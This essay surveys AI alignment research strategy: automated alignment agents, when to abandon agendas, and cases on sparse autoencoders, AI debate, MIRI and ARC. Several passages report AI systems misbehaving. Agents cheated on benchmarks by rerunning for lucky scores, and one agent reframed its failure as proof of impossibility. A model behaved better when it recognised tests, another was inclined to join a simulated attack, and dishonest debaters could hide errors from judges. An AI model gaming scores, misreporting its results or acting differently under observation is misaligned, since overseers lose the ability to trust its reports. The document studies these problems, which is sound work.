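The benchmarks are still easier to satisfy than the belief that matters, because getting a small model to stop stating falsehoods under pressure is much easier than ensuring that a capable one has no hidden aims. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in one version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

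Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This partly answers the doubt left by the April experiment, since the agent got results on a commercial-scale model. But the agent searched for a fix directly on that model, so the result doesn't show that fixes found on small models also work on very large ones.

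The work was first announced as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", better describes what was tested.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no benchmark could grade. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. Each paper's researchers wrote out its main question without hinting at the answer. An agent then had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, further credit for experiments, and internet access to write a paper answering it. The original researchers graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

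The alignment question was whether people can break a language model's "persona" into traits and control them by editing the model's weights. The other question was how to detect when a model for tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

The researchers rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Their first hypotheses also resembled the researchers' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ambitious ones too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

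In the other project, the agent changed what would count as success. After failing several times to build a detector, it wrote a paper claiming that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A human researcher who treats a few failed proofs as a refutation makes the same mistake.

Kirgis and colleagues set their own passing score more carefully. Before the experiment, they defined success as at least a weak accept from the original researchers, and asked 12 collaborators to predict the result. The median forecast was a 30% chance of success. They also defined a moderate success, in which an agent impressed the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper. The collaborators gave this a 60% chance. The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting, so people could still argue about whether the agents had met the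 lower standard.

Eight of the 12 collaborators also said that if an agent fell short, better software around the model might have made the difference. So Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, and saw many of the same failures. This weakens the software explanation, though one repeat can't rule it out.

Two papers are a small sample, since both attempts would fail a quarter of the time even if agents could answer half of such questions well. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

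Newer results make bad luck a less likely explanation. The benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (2026) has agents write follow-ups to recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, and grades the follow-ups on criteria set by the original papers' authors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that none of 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three stages of grading, and only 21 passed the stage for research integrity. Failing one criterion meant failing the stage, so it would help to know how many human papers would pass. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers by agents that chose their own questions. Two AI reviewers found the papers mostly correct but not very original, and neither clearly recommended any for a conference's main programme.

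### Why both results can be true

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models doesn't explain the results. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, see a score within hours and try again. People had already chosen the failures, built the benchmarks and decided what would count as cheating. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was good enough and when to start over, and these were the decisions they made badly.

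The human comparisons also differ in ways that make the results look further apart. In Chen and colleagues' study, only the agents could revise their work. In the other study, the agents had six days to meet the standard of researchers who had spent months on the question. Neither study gave people and agents the same task, time and feedback.

The two studies therefore address different versions of the crux:

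| Version of the crux | Evidence so far | What it suggests for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can fix alignment failures that people can already measure. | Mostly yes on small models, with one promising result on a larger one (Chen and colleagues) | Leave much of the search for fixes to agents. Build better benchmarks and check the results. |
| AI systems can take an open question and produce a sound, useful answer. | Not with the models tested in mid-2026 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Let agents do the engineering, but decide what to test and when to give up on an approach. |
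| People can tell when AI-run alignment research is wrong. | Neither study tested this on convincing work. | Find out before relying on research that has no score. |

The last version may matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. The bad papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were easy to reject, but agents' mistakes may become harder to see as the agents improve.

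Agents sometimes break the rules when a score is available. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. The researchers caught the cheating by having AI systems read the agents' records, including their reasoning. This might not work on an agent that was trying harder to hide its cheating.

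### A test that would separate the remaining views

Some people who accept both results think agents will soon run whole alignment projects, perhaps with better software or the next model. Others think agents will still need a person to choose between approaches. Either group could also worry that people will miss errors in the agents' work. One experiment could test all three beliefs.

An organisation could collect 12 unpublished alignment questions that have no benchmark, and give each to three teams for the same six days: agents alone, agents with a researcher who directs them for an hour a day, and researchers working as they normally do. The people who know each question best would write its grading criteria before the work began, and experts who didn't know which team had written which paper would grade the papers. Separately, other experts would check a mixture of sound papers and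 papers with planted errors. The sound papers matter because the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues saw only bad drafts, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

| Belief | Agents alone | Agents with a director | Experts checking for planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can run whole projects | Pass about as often as researchers | Do little better than agents alone | Either result |
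| Agents need a director | Rarely pass | Pass much more often than agents alone | Either result |
| People will miss important errors | Either result | Either result | Miss many of them |

The organisation might decide in advance to conclude that a director helps if the directed agents pass at least four more questions than the agents alone. If the true pass rates were 50% with a director and 10% without, and each attempt were independent, the experiment would detect the difference about 74% of the time. If both rates were really 10%, it would wrongly find a difference about 1% of the time.

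If directors make a large difference, experienced researchers should spend more of their time directing agents. If agents alone match the researchers, people should concentrate on choosing questions and checking answers. If both kinds of agent team do badly, researchers should keep doing open-ended work themselves and use agents for the engineering. If the experts miss most of the planted errors, the case for debate would be stronger, because researchers should find better ways of checking before handing much of the work to agents.

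People who expect different results should design the experiment together. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the study of unpublished questions, write on AI as Normal Technology that they want "adversarial collaborators" on their core team in future. They also plan to repeat their tests regularly, which is necessary because a result about one year's models will become outdated.

The planted errors are the easiest part to try first because they require no new research. A few alignment researchers could each take a paper they know well, put a serious mistake in one copy, and see whether colleagues who haven't read the original find it. If they usually miss it, that alone is a reason to work on checking.

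## Deciding whether to continue, change or stop

A bad test result doesn't automatically mean that a researcher should leave her agenda. Suppose the researcher who was choosing between agendas A and B chose A, a way to detect deception in today's models, and her experiment on the largest available model failed. She now thinks the method has a 0.2 probability of working on much more capable models, so A is worth 2.8 to her and B is worth 4. Those figures favor switching, but they don't include the time and effort switching would take.

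### What it costs to switch

Moving to B might mean spending months reading, losing a collaborator and searching for a new funder. If all this reduces B's value to her by 1.5 units, B is worth only 2.5, which is less than 2.8, so she should stay with A.

What she would lose by switching lowers her threshold for leaving A from 1/3 to 1/6. A colleague working on B who would lose as much by switching should move to A only if he gives the method a probability above 1/2. If both put the probability at 0.3, they agree about everything, yet she should stay with A and he should stay with B, which an outsider could easily mistake for stubbornness.

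The experiment was worth 0.6 units when she could switch freely. But if switching loses her 1.5 units, she stays with A whatever the result, so the experiment is worth nothing to her decision.

What she would lose by switching is a convenient excuse for staying, so she should count it carefully. She should leave out the two years she has already spent on A, because she can't get them back either way. She also takes the loss only once, while the advantage of a better agenda continues. Suppose her figures are for two years of work and both agendas would be worth twice as much over four. Then A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 6.5 after subtracting the loss from switching, so she should switch. She can often reduce the loss by looking for a version of B that uses the skills she already has.

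Four documented cases show how organisations have made such decisions in practice.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many features in the hope that each has a readable meaning. The work rested on the belief that these tools would make models far easier to understand. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model, so the team couldn't check this belief directly and tested one of its consequences instead. If sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make possible something that simpler methods don't.

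Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They had expected a classifier that used only a few features to cope well with unfamiliar data, because it would ignore accidental patterns. They would have been encouraged if it had beaten the simpler method, or come close while working differently. But they published this expectation with the results and gave no probability at which they would stop.

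The task was to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). The data also included decoys, such as a request to count the words in a harmful-looking text. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

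The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in one layer of the network. On the unfamiliar data, it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A classifier using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

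Part of the trouble was that the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data than one trained on the activity itself.

The autoencoders did help in one way. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have told the examples apart by detecting questions rather than harmful content. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

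Smith and colleagues found all this disheartening but didn't think it was enough by itself to change direction. They also considered negative results from other projects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders with simple methods. According to a post about that work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong method to compare against, although they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. The two projects aren't fully independent evidence, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, worked on both.

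The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool. It said it might return to that research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test didn't fit the belief. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data, because that also requires classifiers to work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and choose which ones the classifier may use. He also argued that when a method that doesn't use interpretability wins, people should lower their opinion of interpretability in general, not only of sparse autoencoders.

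Nanda replied that the probing result was only part of his evidence. He said sparse autoencoders had failed at several tasks and had many technical flaws, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things nobody had thought to look for. If they were very good, he thought, convincing uses would be easier to find. Smith and colleagues, on Nanda's team, conceded part of the objection, saying that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should have beaten the probe.

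Marks and the team also had different ideas about how the research would be useful. Marks had never expected a complete and exact account of a model's concepts, so he wasn't much troubled by the discovery that sparse autoencoders sort a model's activity only roughly. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete account should change their minds a good deal.

Later evidence mostly supports the team's caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. In 2024 the team mainly measured its progress by how accurately its autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity, so it could have kept improving its scores without getting closer to the network's real concepts.

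### The team's second change of direction

The team went further at the end of November 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move from reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability. The team would try the simplest methods first and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025) presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin had earlier introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

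The team's favourite example was Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave in 0% of tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers weakened that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They worked out the adjustment from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

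Unusually, the announcement has a section on which of the team's beliefs are "load-bearing". The two it names are that the priority is for AGI to go well and that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team says either would be enough to support some of its approach. So neither belief alone is a crux for the whole approach, and a critic would have to refute both.

Richard Ngo criticized this way of choosing research. He argued that asking in advance how research will pay off steers people away from the biggest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps, and that Ngo should have made clear that this disagreement was the crux between him and Nanda. Ngo answered that he had tried to do so in his first two paragraphs,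 and added a note separating them from his broader complaint about the field.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by an OpenAI researcher published days after the announcement, argued for continuing on the grounds that methods people understand are more likely to survive a change in AI design, or at least to give warning before they fail. It also pointed to progress since 2022, when the best explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Researchers have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did so by building new models designed to be simple, which may be much easier than explaining an existing one.

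### Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

Debate researchers ran into a more specific obstacle. They had hoped that two AI debaters could lead a human judge to the right answer whenever there was an argument for it that a person could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. The debaters would go straight to the step they disagreed about, and the judge would rule on that step.

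The original mathematical results on debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but researchers hoped that capable ones would know where to look for a mistake. Both this hope and the possibility that debaters wouldn't know where to look had been discussed publicly, and some researchers had raised that possibility years earlier.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which people debated physics questions under the proposed rules. They had fixed several earlier problems. For example, they stopped debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements by letting an opponent question a saved copy of the debater about what it had meant. But they found no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could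 find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large non-prime number whose factors nobody has published. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the claims must be false but not which one, since anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number. The judge hears the dishonest debater say that every step is probably fine and the honest debater say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

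An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. If the honest argument has a hundred steps and depends on all of them, the dishonest side can say that one step is probably wrong without saying which. A judge who checks a few steps at random will find no errors in the honest argument and will almost always find none in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work only for arguments that are fairly short or that survive a few mistakes, and that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. They turned partly to studying whether people could trust what a model learns from data without checking each answer by debate. Other researchers kept debate and changed its rules. Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed how an honest debater could win with a manageable amount of computing. But the debaters had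 to write out the whole argument, and debate had been attractive because it avoided that.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored the shortcut by giving the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
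4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose Alice's argument depends on all of its hundred steps and contains a mistake that neither she nor Bob can find. Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time, so he can consistently doubt her conclusion. Alice can't tell which of his probabilities is wrong, and on average she gains nothing by guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can assign such probabilities with computing power comparable to hers.

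An honest Alice has to avoid such arguments, because Bob could doubt them in the same way. She needs an argument that is stable, in the sense used in the debate safety case. Suppose she has 11 independent pieces of evidence, and her conclusion follows if at least six are sound. If each is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is more than 99.9% likely, and it would still be very likely if Bob lowered each probability slightly. The rewards also grow each round, so that Bob can't profit from lying at the start and telling the truth later.

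Even a true claim loses the debate if it has no stable argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open how often important questions have stable arguments. Like the safety case, the method assumes that judges have no systematic biases. Alice and Bob must have similar knowledge, since a much stronger Alice could hide a mistake from Bob. Training must also bring both debaters close to the strategies the theorem describes.

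The main theorem in an early version of the proof contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers, now listed as authors, found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Anyone who treated the June 2025 theorem as settled was relying on a faulty proof.

Beth Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020 and found the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, thought many people should change their minds more than that, because the remaining problem affects only whether true claims can win. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way, since even in 2020 a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Geoffrey Irving agreed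 with her that the field needed better experiments with people.

### MIRI's failed research push

In 2017 MIRI began a new research push, which Nate Soares described in general terms in 2018. Its researchers hoped to find foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and aim than networks trained in the usual way. The crux was whether a small group could make enough progress before others built very capable AI.

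MIRI kept most of the work private and published no conditions under which it would stop. Outsiders had only a few hints, such as Buck Shlegeris's estimate of a 50% chance that his own work there was useful.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the push had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The evidence was its leaders' judgment that progress was slow, which nobody else could check because the research was private. MIRI had no replacement ready and spent some time looking for one.

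In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Persuading politicians and the public also looked more promising than it had in 2020, because in 2023 they had begun to take the danger of AI much more seriously. This could have changed MIRI's choice even if its opinion of its research had stayed the same.

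In 2022, Paul Christiano criticised the inference from MIRI's experience. He wrote that Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is very hard seemed to come largely from his own attempts at it. He argued that few people had worked on the problem, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most problems that established fields solve routinely. On this view, MIRI had good reason to stop after it failed, but its failure was only weak evidence that others should stop too. Ngo makes a related complaint in the discussion of Google DeepMind's announcement. He worries that younger researchers will abandon the search for a fundamental understanding of intelligence without having tried it, whereas he thinks MIRI's founders at least knew what they were giving up.

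### Criticism of the Alignment Research Center's agenda

The belief at stake for ARC was that trained networks have explanations, which it had expressed beforehand in the no-coincidence conjecture.

In spring 2025 David Matolcsi published a series of posts on obstacles in ARC's agenda. He offered arguments rather than experiments, and discussed three parts of the plan in turn.

The first part is finding the explanations. A language model does well partly because it has learned facts about the world from its training data, so an explanation of its success may have to account for those facts as well as the network.

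The second is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which developers would raise an alarm when a model behaves well for a different reason than usual. For example, a security system might normally report that a diamond is safe because the diamond is there, but one day report the same thing because somebody has tampered with the camera. Detecting such changes is hard because every new situation differs a little from the old ones, so the method has to separate harmless differences from dangerous ones.

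The third is estimating the probability of very rare and harmful outputs. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, developers would need about a billion trials to expect to see it once, so an estimate based on understanding the network could be very valuable. But someone still has to specify what counts as a catastrophe and which situations the model will encounter.

ARC continued, but in 2025 it turned to the goal of beating random sampling. The new goal suits the third part of the plan and gives ARC something to measure, though the timing doesn't show that Matolcsi's posts caused the change. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and challenged others to explain them. The largest language models have many billions of parameters, so even fully explaining every network in AlgZoo would leave most of the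 original question open.

Some people who once shared the underlying belief have also come to doubt it. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* became less optimistic that heuristic arguments could make people's explanations of networks reliable. One reason was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off, making it hard to learn what any part does.

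### How well stated cruxes predicted the decisions

Nobody in these cases published a threshold beforehand and then acted on it. ARC's conjecture was the most precise of the stated beliefs, and ARC changed direction although nobody had refuted it, so a funder who had waited for a disproof would have missed the change.

The stated assumptions were better at showing where trouble would come from than how people would respond to it. The early theorems about debate assumed unlimited computing power, and that is where the obstacle appeared. Barnes and Christiano responded partly by looking to other methods, while Brown-Cohen and Irving changed the rules of debate. Marks and Nanda saw the same results on sparse autoencoders and disagreed about what followed. To predict a decision, an outsider also has to know what the person would do instead and why they valued the agenda.

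What people did instead depended a good deal on their skills. Google DeepMind listed its interpretability researchers' unusual strengths, such as working with a model's internal activity and investigating odd behaviour in depth, and picked safety problems that needed them. This made the switch easier. The researchers who repaired debate did so by proving a theorem, using complexity theory and game theory. MIRI had the hardest switch, since policy and communication need different people. It had to hire them, and it parted with its agent foundations researchers in 2024.

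Money can keep an agenda going or let an organisation leave one. When the prover-estimator protocol came out, Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, used the discussion to advertise grants of up to £200,000 for further research. MIRI received about $20 million in two cryptocurrency donations in 2021, which probably made it easier to change course without convincing a grant-maker. Google DeepMind's team says it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. That may well be true, although a team under such pressure would also have reason to deny it.

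Staff can also disagree with each other. Nanda said his team was divided over how much weight to give the probing result, so the team's crux was partly a compromise between several people's cruxes.

Four cases can't show how often stated cruxes predict decisions, and these are unusual because the people involved explained themselves in public. Many agendas end when a grant runs out or a researcher takes another job, and nobody writes a post about it. Most of the accounts also date from after the decision, when people can easily remember their reasons as tidier than they were. An organisation could provide better evidence by writing a dated statement each year of what would make it stop, even if it kept the statement private until later.

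### Lakatos on protecting a programme

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists are often right to keep a theory after evidence seems to refute it. He thought they work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they can change when something goes wrong.

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers proposed another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

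The two moves looked equally reasonable at the time, so Lakatos judged a programme by what its changes led to. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true, and degenerating if its changes only explain away failures.

Debate fits this description well. Its core is the idea that AI systems arguing against each other can help a weaker judge, and the rules of the debate belong to the protective belt. The new rules did more than explain away the failure of 2020, because they led to a new theorem and to the idea of stability. But the theorem is about idealised debaters, and it hasn't yet been shown to hold for real ones. The programme would be clearly progressive if people using the new rules could settle the kind of physics question they couldn't settle with the old ones.

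The case for continuing ambitious interpretability is weaker. The smaller explanations reported in 2025 are a real improvement, but mostly in models built to be easy to explain. Work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 looked more like degeneration. The scores improved, but Google DeepMind later admitted it couldn't say what a given score meant for what it wanted to do.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme. He allowed that a scientist could rationally stay with one in the hope of a recovery, as long as she was honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, this standard could never establish that anyone should stop. Lakatos replied, in part, that journals could refuse to publish the papers and foundations could refuse to fund the work.

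Alignment researchers have more reason than astronomers to set a deadline, because a programme that recovers after very capable AI arrives may be too late to help. Google DeepMind now gives exploratory work about two weeks to show early signs of progress, and recommends extending a project at most once if the researchers haven't found a task to test it on. Two weeks would be far too short for theory like ARC's, but a theorist can still name a result she expects within a year and say what she'll do if she doesn't get it.

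### Kitcher on dividing the work

A researcher may have a reason to continue even if she accepts that another agenda is more likely to succeed. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that the best choice for a scientific community can differ from what its members would do if each picked the most promising approach. Each person who joins an approach usually adds less than the one before, so at some point a newcomer adds more to the less likely approach.

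Suppose ten researchers can each choose between two approaches, which succeed or fail independently. With plenty of people, the first approach has a 60% chance of success and the second has 30%. The first researcher on an approach gives it half of its full chance, the second adds half of what remains, and so on.

| Working on the first approach | Working on the second | Chance that at least one succeeds |
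|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 66% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

Even if all ten researchers agreed that the first approach is twice as likely to work, the community would still do best with four of them working on the second.

Kitcher also noticed that less noble motives can help. Suppose each researcher wants credit, and those who work on a successful approach share the credit equally. The first approach then becomes less attractive as more researchers join it. In this example, seven researchers would end up on the first approach and three on the second, which is almost as good as the best division. If all ten instead wanted only to work on the approach most likely to succeed, they would all choose the first.

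Then the disagreement about interpretability is mostly about how many people should take the ambitious approach and how many the pragmatic one. Google DeepMind says that ambitious reverse engineering should be one bet among several, and that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work. Defenders of the ambitious approach also praise pragmatic work, and one commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different things. Google DeepMind suspects that too few people are taking the pragmatic approach, but says it finds it hard to tell whether too many are working on ambitious reverse engineering. Counting who is working on what might therefore do more to settle the disagreement than arguing further about whether networks can be fully explained.

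Kitcher's argument is a weaker reason to persist when two approaches depend on the same crux. It also doesn't imply that everyone already working on an unlikely approach should stay. If eight of the ten researchers were on the second approach, several of them should move, ideally those who would lose the least by switching.
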